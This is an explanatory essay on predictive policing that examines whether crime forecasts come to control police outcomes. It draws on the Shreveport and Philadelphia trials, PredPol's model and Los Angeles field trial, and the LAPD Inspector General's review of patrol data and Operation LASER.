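# How predictive policing can come to control the outcomes it was meant to inform

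## What predictive policing is and how a forecast can come to decide

Predictive policing is the use of statistical forecasts of crime, offenders or victims to decide where police go or whom they deal with. The name caught on in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, began working with federal officials on forecasting crime from data. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a think-tank evidence review, the National Institute of Justice paid seven American agencies to develop models in 2009 and backed working programmes in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, two years later. A 2013 guide from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, sorted the methods by what they try to predict: where and when crimes will occur, who will offend, who will become a victim, and who committed a crime that has already happened.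 The last is closer to detective work than to forecasting, and in practice two families of tool emerged. Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime is likely, and marks those areas for police. Person-based prediction scores or lists individuals by their estimated chance of offending or of being harmed.

People were trying to predict crime long before the software existed. In the late 1920s Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, used the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees to estimate who would reoffend, and American judges and parole boards now rely on methods descended from his. Police tracked crime with pins in wall maps. In *Policing Predictive Policing*, the law professor Andrew Ferguson (2017) therefore called the new software more a shift in tools than in strategy.

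### A box and a list

The best-known place-based product, PredPol, grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and university researchers. Its first versions forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Victims usually report those crimes, so police have a fair idea how many there are, and criminologists had good evidence that they cluster. After one burglary, nearby houses face a higher risk for a while, either because the burglar now knows the street or because the houses share a weakness, such as the same flimsy back door. One study that Ferguson cites found that the added risk extended 400 metres and lasted about a month. The software used past crime reports to choose patrol boxes, which were squares on the map about 500 feet on a side, for extra patrol during a shift. In Santa Cruz, California, officers picked up the maps at morning roll call and visited the boxes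 when they were not answering calls.

Some place-based tools instead make predictions from features of the surroundings. Risk terrain modelling, developed at Rutgers University, maps features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so it can flag a corner with no recorded crime. But it sometimes uses police records too. The version for shootings also included the locations of drug arrests and the home addresses of some parolees.

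In Kansas City's person-based programme, analysts began with suspects in murders, shootings and other serious assaults. They searched every formal police contact with those suspects for people arrested or stopped alongside them, then did the same for those associates. A person could therefore enter the network after a single stop alongside an associate of a suspect. Police invited more than 120 people to meetings in April 2013, and 38 came. Those attending were warned that further violence would bring severe consequences and were offered help with jobs, schooling and addiction. People who offended afterwards were punished more harshly. Ferguson repeats a federal prosecutor's account of a man in the programme who got 15 years for having a bullet in his pocket.

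Tools that flag places and tools that flag people can both be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a person or place wrongly flagged as high risk, and a false negative is one wrongly left unflagged. Wrongly flagging a place may waste some petrol and an hour of patrol, but wrongly flagging a person can send a detective to the home of someone who was not going to commit a crime.

### How a forecast travels

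Every forecast is built from crime records, and it matters how each crime came to be recorded. Reported crime is recorded because a victim or witness told the police, and discovered crime because an officer was there to see it. Ferguson cites an estimate that American police detect only one in every 200 to 500 illegal retail drug sales, so a database of drug offences largely shows where officers were looking. Burglary data more closely reflect where burglaries happen, though they miss victims who never call, and people who distrust the police call less. Rashida Richardson of Northeastern University said in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of an expert workshop, that crime data contain only what people report or police find, and that police in segregated American cities have long looked harder in some neighbourhoods than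 in others.

The model then identifies factors that accompanied past crime records, such as a burglary nearby the week before, payday, a dark evening or a concert. Strictly, it estimates the chance that another crime will be recorded, since it learns only from records. By this stage, people have already decided such things as which offences to include and how large an area to mark.

Next, a police manager turns the forecast into an instruction. The model estimates only that one square carries more risk than its neighbours, and the manager tells officers to go there between calls. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, called this step the "handoff problem" at the same workshop, because an officer who receives a forecast often has no settled rule for what to do with it. Some will follow it exactly. Others will use an override, which is a decision by an officer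 or analyst to depart from the forecast. Joh's own example is an officer who has seen several forecasts for one part of town and starts favouring it on days when no forecast points there. The software's designers never intended this, and it would not appear in a log of overrides.

A patrol car may scare off a thief and leave no record, but when officers stop, search or arrest people, those actions go into the database. A feedback loop forms when forecasts direct police, police activity creates records, and those records shape the next forecasts. PredPol responded to this concern by saying that it used reported crime and left out arrests. Ferguson took the reply seriously but found a gap in it. If an officer on patrol catches a man breaking into a car, the event is both an arrest and a reported theft, and it is in the data because the officer was on that street. Researchers have since used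 simulations to explore how far such loops run in real cities.

### Ferguson's warning

Ferguson's article examines nine weak points of predictive tools, from bad data to security. In the section on administration, he warns that when a police force invests time and energy in building a predictive strategy, "the risk becomes that the technology will control the outcome." He concedes this on the way to a more hopeful point, though it is easy to misremember as the article's thesis. He supports the warning in the preceding pages, where he explains how managers come to follow the data.

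He argued that managers gradually come to pursue whatever the system measures. If it measures arrests, the force produces arrests. He pointed to New York, where pressure for numbers fed a policy of stopping and frisking people, and to Ferguson, Missouri, where police concentrated on fines. Both practices did lasting damage to relations with residents. Arrests and fines are proxy measures, which are easy to count and stand in for the real goal. Predictive software adds new ones, such as time spent in a patrol box. If supervisors reward officers for that time, officers will spend it in the box, whether or not that is the best way to prevent a burglary.

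People also tend to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Ferguson expected this bias to send patrol cars to the wrong squares and, with person-based tools, to bring police into contact with people they wrongly suspected. This part of his case is weaker than it looks, because the research behind it concerns aircraft crews and the design of decision software. Separate evidence is needed to show whether working police officers behave the same way.

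A forecast can also confirm itself. Officers go to the marked area and make arrests there, and those arrests make the area look worse in the next forecast. Ferguson took the argument further by drawing on Bernard Harcourt, a legal scholar who argued that concentrating on a high-risk group can raise crime overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that police watch 1,000 people closely and mostly ignore 9,000 others. The attention cuts the offending rate in the watched group from 10 per cent to 8, which means 20 fewer offenders. If the others notice that the patrols have gone and their rate rises from 5 per cent to 5.5, that adds 45 offenders. The total has risen by 25, but arrest figures drawn mostly from the watched group would hardly show it, so the forecast could keep looking right while the strategy built on it failed. The result depends on how strongly each group responds to policing,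 which is rarely known, and other scholars have disputed Harcourt's conclusion.

Forecasts can also shift power inside a police force. Ferguson's precedent is CompStat, the management system that Bratton and his colleague Jack Maple championed in the New York police in the 1990s. Commanders studied weekly changes in the crime figures and had to answer in meetings for what had happened in their districts. The figures shaped staffing, tactics and where officers went. CompStat counted past crimes and made no forecasts, but Ferguson credits it with contributing to the fall in crime and with moving decisions away from street officers and towards whoever controlled the data. Both effects reappear in the later argument about prediction. An outside audit also confirmed that police staff, whose careers depended on the figures, had manipulated some of them. A forecast for one block on one shift goes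 further than CompStat did, because it influences choices that patrol officers used to make themselves.

Ferguson still saw uses for the software. Right after the warning, he wrote that "sometimes other synergies result", referring to the Shreveport trial, where the tool did not reduce crime but did push officers towards gathering information. A force might even adopt prediction for that purpose. Elsewhere he suggests that police could ask why a box keeps appearing and fix the street lighting, or plot patrols on the same map as crimes to see where they had failed to go. The Shreveport example also raises a concern about control, which is a separate question from harm. If a force buys a tool to cut burglary and ends up with a different style of policing, the tool has shaped the result, even if everyone likes it.

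### What would count as control

Any forecast that police use will influence something. Saying that it controls the outcome is a stronger claim, which could be true in four ways.

The software may also come to set the goal. For example, a police chief wants fewer break-ins, but the software can count officers' visits to the boxes it marks on the map, and a year later the weekly meeting is about visits. Comparing what the force said it wanted before the purchase with what supervisors now ask their officers about can show whether this has happened.

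A forecast may direct police action, which in a weak sense is its purpose. This direction becomes control when officers go to the area or house the forecast flags even though their own knowledge points elsewhere, or when the forecast displaces work that nobody has decided to drop.

A forecast may supply the evidence of its own success. An arrest in the predicted area can be counted as a correct forecast, and an absence of crime there can be credited to the patrol's deterrent effect, so either result counts in the software's favour. Selective reporting can also make the software look successful. Police in Alhambra, California, reported that after a year with predictive software thefts from cars had fallen by 21 per cent and car thefts by 8. Ferguson lists this among the early successes, but notes in a footnote that home burglaries there rose by 17 per cent and robberies by 22. None of these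 figures shows what effect the software had, since there was no comparison with similar areas policed without it. If an evaluation goes badly, the vendor can reply that the current version has fixed the problem and so, as Ferguson feared, put off accountability indefinitely.

Finally, the human decision may become a formality. An officer or analyst still has to approve the forecast but lacks the time, information or support from superiors to reject it. Counting overrides is of limited help in detecting this, because staff who accept 95 per cent of forecasts may be rubber-stamping them, or the forecasts may be good. One would need to know whether staff depart from the forecast when it is wrong, and whether they suffer for doing so.

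A police force can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it may let officers ignore any box but still judge success by how often they visit the boxes.

### The officer without the software

Every case needs to be compared with what the same officers would have done on their own. Police have always predicted which corners and which people deserve attention, using earlier arrests, complaints and station talk, a less organized form of past records. Their biases shaped the old records and still affect how they patrol. Ferguson conceded that biased data "may not be any worse than the existing policing practice", and that supporters could fairly claim the software might reduce bias or, at worst, leave things as they were.

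Research on unaided judgement elsewhere in criminal justice offers some support for the software. Ferguson cites one legal scholar's summary that experts' personal assessments of dangerousness beat chance but are much less accurate than statistical ones, and an older review that found the two about equal in roughly two fifths of studies. Neither tested a patrol officer deciding which street to drive down. For software that forecasts where crime will happen, the fair comparison is often with an ordinary map of past crimes. R Street Institute notes that where place-based prediction has worked, it has largely followed the same logic as sending officers where crime concentrates, so it is hard to say what the algorithm adds to a well-drawn map.

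Ferguson did not extend his concession to lists of people. The more a database holds about someone, the easier it is to assemble enough suspicion for a stop or an arrest, and he thought it unacceptable for biased data to justify taking away anyone's liberty. An error in a model also reaches every car that gets the map, while one officer's bad hunch mostly affects that officer's shift. The model's error looks objective too, and a civil liberties advocate whom Ferguson quotes said the algorithm lets police "launder" a belief they already held. But a forecast can leave a record that outsiders can check, which a hunch usually doesn't.

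### Use in 2026

Forecasting is now largely sold as part of broader products. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, took over the clients of Geolitica, formerly PredPol, and, according to R Street Institute, now includes prediction in a wider suite. Sales pitches now emphasise "data fusion" and "real-time intelligence". NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) found that hundreds of American police departments run real-time crime centres, which bring cameras, emergency calls and plate readers onto one screen. The manufacturer Axon says that the number of agencies using its version, Fusus, has more than doubled since 2024, when it was just over 100. *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software* (Firstenberg, 2026) reported in December that many Bay Area agencies were buying a rival platform, Peregrine. Much of what these platforms do is search and surveillance, and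 it is hard to tell from the sales figures how much forecasting they do. But person-based prediction has reappeared in traffic policing. Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over* describes an October 2026 paper from the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, on algorithms that search plate-reader data for "suspicious" journeys and alert police, who may then look for a minor traffic offence to justify a stop. It is unclear how often this happens. In some documented cases officers hid the real reason for the stop, which would keep the forecast out of the record that a court or an auditor would check.

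## The Shreveport trial, in which tactics changed and crime did not

Ferguson's example of a forecasting tool that changed police work without cutting crime comes from Shreveport, Louisiana, where the police tested their own model in 2012. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood evaluated the test for RAND in 2014 and called it the first published randomised trial of predictive policing. They interviewed officers and analysts over two years and went on patrol with them, so their report covers how police used the forecasts as well as what happened to crime.

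### The model

Police in Shreveport already sent extra patrols to places where burglaries and thefts had clustered, and they wanted to send them before the clusters formed. The department's analysts first tried forecasting crime for whole districts and beats, but officers could do little with forecasts for areas that large. So the analysts divided the map into squares 400 feet on a side, about a city block, and estimated the probability of at least one property crime in each during the coming month. They coloured a square red if the probability was above 60 per cent and orange if it was between 40 and 60.

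They used logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event from a set of measurements. The model had seven inputs. One was whether people on probation or parole lived in the square. Three were counts of property crime there: over the past six months, over the past two weeks and in the same month a year earlier. The rest were six-month counts of vandalism, disorder calls to 911 and juvenile arrests. The model contained no demographic or economic data, as RAND pointed out in response to worries about discrimination, but arrests and parole addresses still bring earlier policing decisions into the forecast.

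When the analysts checked the model against the second half of 2011, the red and orange squares together contained 48 per cent of property crime. But the model's probabilities were far too high. It assigned each red square at least a 60 per cent chance of a property crime in any month, and one was recorded only 25 per cent of the time.

### The trial

The trial was designed to compare the forecasts with ordinary maps of recent crime. It ran in six of the city's 13 districts for 29 weeks, from June to December 2012. The police put four high-crime districts in one group and two with moderate crime in another, then chose at random within each group which districts would get the forecasts. Three did, and the three control districts kept using the maps. The control districts could still pay officers overtime to patrol the latest trouble spots, or call in a citywide response unit. The forecast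 districts had a federal grant to pay for overtime in the red and orange squares.

The plan was much less specific about what officers should do when they reached a red square. Commanders were supposed to review the forecasts and agree on an approach at monthly meetings, but the meetings never took place.

Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 offences per district where officers had the forecasts and by about 24 where they did not. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 53.6, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 120 fewer crimes per district to 90 more. The districts had averaged about 340 property crimes each over those months of 2011.

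The trial was so small that it was unlikely to detect a fall in crime. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real effect. Researchers usually want it to be 80 or 90 per cent, but in Shreveport it was between 10 and 30. For the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in crime in the forecast districts, the fall would have had to be about 30 per cent. That is a large effect to expect from a better map when the control districts were running special patrols too. RAND carefully concludes that there was no statistical evidence of a reduction, but in one passage it says the programme did not reduce property crime, which the figures cannot support. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, an entry in a catalogue of policing studies, lists the trial as "rigorous" with "no evidence of an effect". Both labels are fair, but a police chief who read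 only those would probably think the question was settled.

The one encouraging result came from two forecast districts that shared a commander, where property crime fell by 35 per cent relative to their controls over the first four months. The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had run. But the gap between forecast and control districts had changed by about as much several times in the previous five years, and the fall continued into September and October, after patrols had decreased. In November and December the forecast districts did worse than the controls, which had by then stepped up their own operations against people stealing holiday presents. RAND concluded only that the early strategy was worth testing again.

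The forecast districts also spent 6 to 10 per cent less than the controls. Their officers worked fewer hours, 5,233 against 5,999, and commanders said they had run short of people to send out, so the lower spending is weak evidence that forecasting saves money.

### On the street

In the two districts with a shared commander, the special patrols did not answer routine calls. Two officers rode in each car, one driving and the other looking for people to talk to. They stopped anyone who seemed suspicious or was breaking a local ordinance. Shreveport, for example, forbids walking in the middle of the road where there is a pavement, and officers believed one of the few reasons to do it was to size up houses and cars. They ran each person's name through police databases and arrested anyone with an outstanding warrant. They could also arrest people with serious convictions for the minor violation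 itself. If someone was on parole or probation and not in good standing, they asked the supervising officer to come to the scene. They gave everyone else a polite warning and asked about local burglaries.

A forecast about places had led to decisions about people, so two men walking down the same road could be treated quite differently depending on their records.

Officers said that earlier operations had aimed for more arrests, but that they now aimed for less crime and "quality arrests", meaning arrests for serious crimes or of people with serious or repeated convictions. Counting quality arrests is better than counting every arrest, but it is still a proxy measure. For example, arresting a man with old burglary convictions for walking in the road would count, whether or not he was planning a crime.

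The patrols also had time to investigate. Officers explained that after an ordinary theft, they usually had to leave for the next call before they could question the neighbours. Detectives with full caseloads then received what was effectively a cold case. The special patrols could canvass the street and call a detective immediately if somebody had a useful lead.

The third district used different tactics. Its commander believed that drugs drove the crime there, so officers asked people about drugs, stopped truants, walked through apartment complexes and visited parolees they knew. They rode alone and answered calls in between. Nobody seems to have replaced the old measure of success, and some officers began to feel that they were making too few arrests and wasting petrol by driving to another hot spot to ask questions. Better overtime was available elsewhere, and few of the cars had air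 conditioning for the Louisiana summer.

Across all three districts, overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month to about 400 after August. Officers filled in 274 street-interview cards in July and 32 in October. It is hard to say how far any of this departed from earlier practice, because before the trial the cards went into a filing cabinet and nobody collected them systematically.

Some officers thought the best result was warmer relations with residents, who waved at patrol cars and offered more tips. They attributed this to the extra questions after a crime and to people seeing the police inconvenience real criminals. But RAND's interviews and focus groups were with police staff. Residents, especially those stopped for walking in the road, might have described relations differently.

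### Who decided

Shreveport is weaker evidence for Ferguson's warning than it first appears. The department built a model to prevent burglary and ended up with a programme of street stops, and the meetings where commanders might have debated that change never happened. But the analysts had no authority to tell commanders how to use the forecasts, so each command improvised.

Yet the original plan already listed more street interviews and more quality arrests among its intended results, on the theory that police can prevent serious crime by dealing early with signs of disorder. So somebody had chosen this style of policing, at least in outline. Commanders dictated the tactics. If the forecast had dictated them, it would be hard to explain why officers with the same kind of map looked for burglars in two districts and asked about drugs in the third.

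Officers began to share what they had learned, and they got the analysts to improve the maps. From the third month, the maps were updated daily and showed recent crimes, suspicious activity, street interviews and where patrols had already been. These changes could be seen as a useful turn to problem-solving prompted by the forecasts, but most of the work officers described was finding suspects and informants. To work out why a particular block kept turning red, they would probably have needed something like the missing meetings.

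The grant may explain more than either interpretation does. It paid for officers who had time to ask questions, and they could have asked the same questions in places picked from an ordinary map. The model usually flagged the same squares from one month to the next, so the analysts, who had planned to run it weekly, switched to monthly runs early in the first month. RAND's researchers watched officers look at a new map and say they already knew where the hot spots were. Those officers thought the value lay in the patrols. The third district's commander said that unless forecasts were much more precise about when and where a crime would occur, his officers would be doing ordinary hot-spot patrols whichever map they used.

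The forecast most influenced where police patrolled, since they had to use the overtime in the coloured squares, but people still chose among those squares. In the two districts with a shared commander, a lieutenant and a crime analyst weighed the forecast against recent activity and skipped squares that had just been patrolled. When the lieutenant was unavailable, the analyst chose alone. This was a small example of a shift Ferguson had seen in CompStat, in which decisions move to whoever handles the data.

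The trial could also have created a feedback loop. Juvenile arrests were among the model's inputs, and officers in the third district were looking for truants in the flagged squares. Any arrests they made could have raised the scores of those squares for the next six months. Nobody measured whether that happened, though RAND advised future researchers to consider how a model should change once police start acting on it.

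### Later trials

Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, and his colleagues ran a larger experiment in Philadelphia with forecasting software called HunchLab. They divided 20 police districts at random into four groups. In the first, officers heard about the forecast areas at roll call. In the second, a marked car patrolled those areas, and its officers did not have to answer ordinary calls. In the third, plain-clothes officers did the same in an unmarked car. The fourth carried on as usual without the software. The researchers spent three months on property crime and three on violent crime.

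With marked cars, property crime in the forecast areas was 31 per cent lower than expected. None of the other arrangements produced a meaningful reduction. Violent crime rose by 24 per cent during the marked patrols, but there was so little of it in the forecast areas that the figure means almost nothing. Marked cars with no other duties may therefore have reduced property crime, but telling officers where crime was forecast had no measurable effect. No group sent marked cars to places chosen from an ordinary crime map, so it is impossible to say how much the forecast contributed.

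Reviewers disagree about whether the 31 per cent is a real effect. Lee, Bradford and Posch's *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), a systematic review of place-based prediction, treats it as significant. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, rates the experiment "No Effects". Ratcliffe and his colleagues thought the reductions were probably too small to affect crime across a district, and acknowledged that the small squares had made statistical power hard to achieve. Shreveport had run into the same difficulty. Its analysts shrank their squares so that officers could act on the forecasts, but smaller squares contain fewer crimes, which makes it harder to tell whether a patrol prevented any. Ralph Taylor, who worked with Ratcliffe, has suggested that researchers consider larger areas, since nobody has shown convincingly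 which scale suits which crime.

The 2024 review by Lee and colleagues covered 161 studies. In 155 of them, researchers only tested models or looked for patterns in past data. Police acted on the results in the other six. Only three of the six tested for displacement, which is crime moving elsewhere when police arrive, and one, a traffic-enforcement programme in Nashville, had no control group. R Street Institute nevertheless describes all six as randomised trials that accounted for displacement. The review excluded models that used crime records alone, so the field trial of PredPol is not among the six.

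Five of the six studies, all but Shreveport's, reported some benefit, though the reviewers warned that successful studies are more likely to be published. In slides presenting the review, Lee and colleagues answered "Not there yet" to the question of whether the proven benefits of these tools were strong enough to offset the concerns about them.

The six had little in common. In Lowell, Massachusetts, researchers ranked places by emergency calls and adjusted the boundaries using officers' knowledge, a cruder method than Shreveport's regression. But in a randomly chosen half of the 34 hot spots, an officer had to study the place and tailor a response to it, and calls about crime fell by about 20 per cent. The Indianapolis trial is better evidence for changing how police choose places. Researchers there compared ordinary hot spots of violent crime with "social harm" spots, which they identified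 from crime, drug overdoses and estimates of what each crime costs. Patrols had a significant effect on violent crime in the harm spots but not in the ordinary ones, with no sign of displacement or of disproportionate arrests of minorities. A significant result in only one set of places doesn't prove that the effects differed. If they did, the gain came at least partly from people's decision, before any model ran, to look for harm instead of counting crimes.

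## Los Angeles and the patrol boxes

PredPol's model was simpler than Shreveport's and used only the type, place and time of past crimes. University researchers adapted it from a method for predicting earthquake aftershocks and published the mathematics, so outsiders can trace how it turned a year of burglary reports into a morning's list of places to patrol. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the version that police tested in Los Angeles and in Kent, England.

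### From crime reports to twenty boxes

The software laid a grid over the map, in cells 150 metres on a side, and gave each cell a score:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λₙ(t) is the score, the rate of crime that the model expects in cell n at time t. In the example below it is in crimes per day.
- μₙ is the cell's background rate, which stays constant and is high where there has been a lot of crime over the past year.
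- Σ adds up one term for each earlier crime in the cell, and tᵢ is the time when crime i happened.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off.
- ω controls how quickly the added risk fades.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72.

A new crime lifts the cell's score by θω at once, and the lift then shrinks by the same proportion every day.

Suppose, with invented values, that θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. Each crime then leads to 0.2 further crimes on average and initially adds 0.02 to the score. Cell A has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or about seven a year, and has had no recent crime. Cell B has half that background rate but had burglaries yesterday and five days ago. Yesterday's burglary adds 0.02 × e^(−0.1), or 0.018, and the older one adds 0.02 × e^(−0.5), or 0.012. Cell B's score is therefore 0.01 + 0.018 + 0.012 = 0.040, which ranks it above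 cell A at 0.020. If neither cell has another crime for two weeks, B's score falls to about 0.017 and A overtakes it. Even with a score of 0.040, B has only about a 2 per cent chance of a crime during a 12-hour shift.

Crime reports do not show which burglaries were aftershocks, so the software had to estimate θ, ω and the background rates together. It started with guessed values and used them to calculate the probability that each recorded crime was a background event or an aftershock of a particular earlier crime. If a third burglary now happened in cell B, the probabilities would be 25 per cent for a background event, 45 per cent for an aftershock of yesterday's burglary and 30 per cent for an aftershock of the older one. The software then recalculated its estimates from these probabilities and repeated both steps until the estimates stabilised. The published formula counts only crimes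 in the same cell, so a burglary across the street adds nothing if a grid line runs down the middle of the road. The formula also does not account for where police have been patrolling. Mohler and colleagues acknowledged this omission, which matters for the later simulation of the algorithm in Oakland.

At four each morning, the software refitted the model to the previous 365 days of reports and ranked every cell. The top 20 in each police division became its patrol boxes, usually for a 12-hour shift, and commanders printed the map for roll call. PredPol always listed 20 boxes, however few crimes had been reported, whereas Shreveport's squares turned red only when they passed a threshold. The boxes covered 1.3 per cent of the land in the Southwest Division and 0.4 per cent in the much larger Foothill Division. People had set the number of boxes and their size, which was about a city block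 in Foothill. Mohler and colleagues said they had also chosen the one-year window subjectively, though in line with other studies.

### The field trial

The trial ran in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a crime analyst and the algorithm separately chose a set of boxes, and a random draw decided which set the officers would get. The maps looked the same, and neither officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Commanders told officers to "get in the box" when they had time and let them choose their tactics. The researchers discarded days when the analyst was away, which left 510 days to compare.

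The researchers compared accuracy using boxes that officers never saw, since a patrol might prevent the crime a box was supposed to predict. In Southwest, the algorithm's unseen boxes captured 4.7 per cent of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, and the analyst's captured 2.1 per cent. Boxes placed at random would have captured about 1 per cent. In Kent, where police gave officers neither set of boxes, the algorithm captured 9.8 per cent of crimes in one district and 6.8 per cent in the other. An analyst who spent three or four hours a day on the predictions captured 6.8 and 4.0 per cent.

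Most crimes still happened outside the boxes. The Southwest figure comes from 46 crimes over 117 days, during which the algorithm would have drawn about 4,700 boxes. So at most about one box in a hundred contained a crime, even though the algorithm did twice as well as the analyst.

None of the Los Angeles analysts did significantly better than a map that counted the past seven days of crime. In Southwest, such a map would have captured 27 crimes to the analyst's 20. The analysts tended to place their boxes where crimes had happened overnight, and only 27 per cent of the Southwest analyst's boxes were in the same place the next day. For the algorithm, the figure was 97 per cent, and 62 per cent of its boxes were still in the same place after a month. Much of the algorithm's advantage probably came from its background rate, which reflects which blocks have trouble all year, rather than from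 its aftershock term. A map of the previous year's crimes might have picked many of the same places. Mohler has reported beating long-run maps on historical data from Chicago, but the trial did not include one, so it cannot show how much the aftershock term added.

The best-known result is a 7.4 per cent reduction in crime. The researchers calculated it by plotting each day's crimes in a division against the minutes that officers had spent in the boxes. On days with the algorithm's boxes, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average level of patrol, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division than the 58 estimated for no patrol in the boxes. With the analysts' boxes, the relationship was less than half as strong and not statistically significant.

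So the 7.4 per cent compares patrolling the algorithm's boxes with patrolling no boxes. CrimeSolutions presents it as a reduction relative to the analysts' patrols, a much stronger finding that Mohler and colleagues did not report. Their tables allow a rough comparison. Foothill had 346 crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's boxes and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. Differences that small do not rule out a modest benefit, but the randomized comparison provides little evidence for one. The estimated relationships between patrol time and crime are also too uncertain to tell apart, since the difference between them is smaller than its standard error.

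Patrol time was not assigned at random. Officers went to the boxes between calls, so a day with many thefts may have left them less time to go. That would link more patrol to less crime even if the patrols deterred no one. The size of this bias is unknown, and it would also have affected the analysts' days, when the relationship was weaker.

Five of the seven authors held stock in PredPol, and two of them had founded it. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The authors disclosed these ties and published enough figures for others to check their claims. But they projected that Los Angeles would save $17 million a year, again assuming that the alternative was no patrol in the boxes.

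### Minutes in the box

The Los Angeles police called the time officers spent in a box "dosage". During the trial, officers logged it by pressing a key in the car when they arrived and when they left. The department later added satellite tracking and a dashboard, built by the data company Palantir, where commanders could view the hours beside the crime figures. Time in the box was clearly only a proxy measure, since it accumulates even when the patrol car is parked all day.

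Outside pressure led to an examination of those minutes. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, published a critical report in May 2018 and asked for an official review, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The Police Commission, the civilian panel that oversees the department, ordered one that August. Its Office of the Inspector General published the result, *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, in 2019.

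The Inspector General found that the department had two records of the time officers spent in PredPol boxes, and that they differed widely. For 2018, the Palantir dashboard recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire Division, while PredPol's own site recorded 901. In Harbor, the dashboard recorded 9 hours and PredPol's site 373. The dashboard depended on officers entering a code when they arrived and cancelling it when they left, and some evidently forgot. PredPol's site used satellite tracking, which avoided that problem but counted any police car that crossed a box. In January 2019, the most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police facility, as did the box with the second-highest amount of patrol time. Five visits were recorded as lasting more than ten hours, although the officers' logs showed them answering calls elsewhere.

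Of the 24,247 visits in that month's tracking data, 74 per cent lasted less than a minute and more than half were over within 30 seconds. Many of those officers were probably just driving down the street. Officers spent a total of about two hours a day in the boxes in each of the city's 21 divisions, or nearly four by the dashboard's figures for 2018. During the trial, they had logged about ten hours a day in each division. The counting methods differ, but the police probably gave the boxes far less attention in ordinary use than in the trial that supposedly showed they worked.

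This fits poorly with Ferguson's prediction that minutes in the boxes would become the goal. The hours recorded on the dashboard did rise by 41 per cent between 2017 and 2018, and patrol time in two divisions had grown during the trial. But the Inspector General described no quota or reward for time in the boxes, and the department still officially measured success by the number of vehicle crimes, the only kind it was using PredPol to forecast by then. If commanders were pressing officers to stay in the boxes, officers were mostly ignoring them. Two to four hours a day in the boxes could not have taken much patrol time away from the rest of a division. Practice may have been different in the early years, when senior officers were watching the tool closely.

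Elizabeth Joh worried about officers acting on remembered forecasts, which the logs would also miss. PredPol's boxes were easy to remember because few of them moved. An officer who had seen the same corner marked for three weeks could keep stopping there after it dropped off the map, and the logs would count that time as ordinary patrol. In the trial, officers with an analyst's map could have done the same at corners the algorithm had often marked, which would have made the analyst's days and the algorithm's days more alike. Mohler and colleagues recognised that one day's patrols might affect crime on the next, but their records of time in the boxes could not show whether officers were patrolling from memory.

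Vehicle crime fell by 3 per cent in 2018, while recorded patrol dosage rose by 41 per cent. The Inspector General declined to draw a conclusion from these figures. After more than seven years of using PredPol, the department could not tell whether it worked, because it had two conflicting records of how much patrol each place had received.

### LASER and the list of twelve

The same review covered Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), which combined lists of people with zones on a map. It began in the Newton Division in 2011 and had spread to 16 of the 21 divisions by 2018. Its designers compared its removal of offenders to laser surgery.

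Under the original rules, analysts gave a person five points each for belonging to a gang, being on parole or probation, having any past arrest with a handgun, and having violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the past two years added one point. Department staff told the Inspector General that this meant an interview card mentioning a gun, but no document defined it. From 2017, every recent arrest for violence and every recent incident involving a gun counted for five points. The 12 people with the most points in each division became its "Chronic Offenders". Officers got bulletins with each person's photograph, address and cars, and commanders could send someone to knock on the person's door, check parole conditions or deliver a letter.

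The list could create a feedback loop. If an officer stopped someone on it and filled in an interview card that mentioned a gun, the card could add a point and help keep the person on the list. Some people had 20 to 45 points for contacts alone, but nobody measured how many of those contacts happened because of the programme.

The scores only partly determined who was on the list. Five of the eight divisions that the Inspector General visited took suggestions for the list from officers or detectives. Three of those five still calculated points so that they could enter the person in the database, and the other two did not use points. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had a score of zero. Among people whose records broke down the points, 44 per cent had no more than one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had none involving a gun. Some divisions listed people whose only arrests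 were for property crime.

These overrides made matters worse for the people concerned. An officer's hunch could put someone with no points on a list of the division's most dangerous people, often with no record of why. The Inspector General thought some local adaptations were sensible, such as Newton's decision not to give its bulletins to officers. But the program had few written rules and nobody in charge across the city, so it was hard to tell a considered departure from a careless one. Another problem was that every division had to find 12 names, however many dangerous people lived there. The review recommended dropping any minimum number and giving people on the list a way to appeal.

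The approved bulletin said that the person was "not wanted at this time" and that being listed did not justify a stop or an arrest. Only nine of the 16 divisions that supplied bulletins used that format. One division told officers to stop the person, and in later versions to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so", although suspicion usually comes before the decision to stop someone.

The known effects on most people on the list seem to have been limited. Almost 30 per cent had no entries in the database after they were added to the list, and officers who went looking for someone failed to find them about 70 per cent of the time. Latino people made up 53 per cent of the active list and Black people 31 per cent, close to their shares of arrests for serious violent crime, though those arrests may themselves have been biased. For about half of the recorded activity, including most arrests and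 stops, the Inspector General could not tell whether LASER had prompted it.

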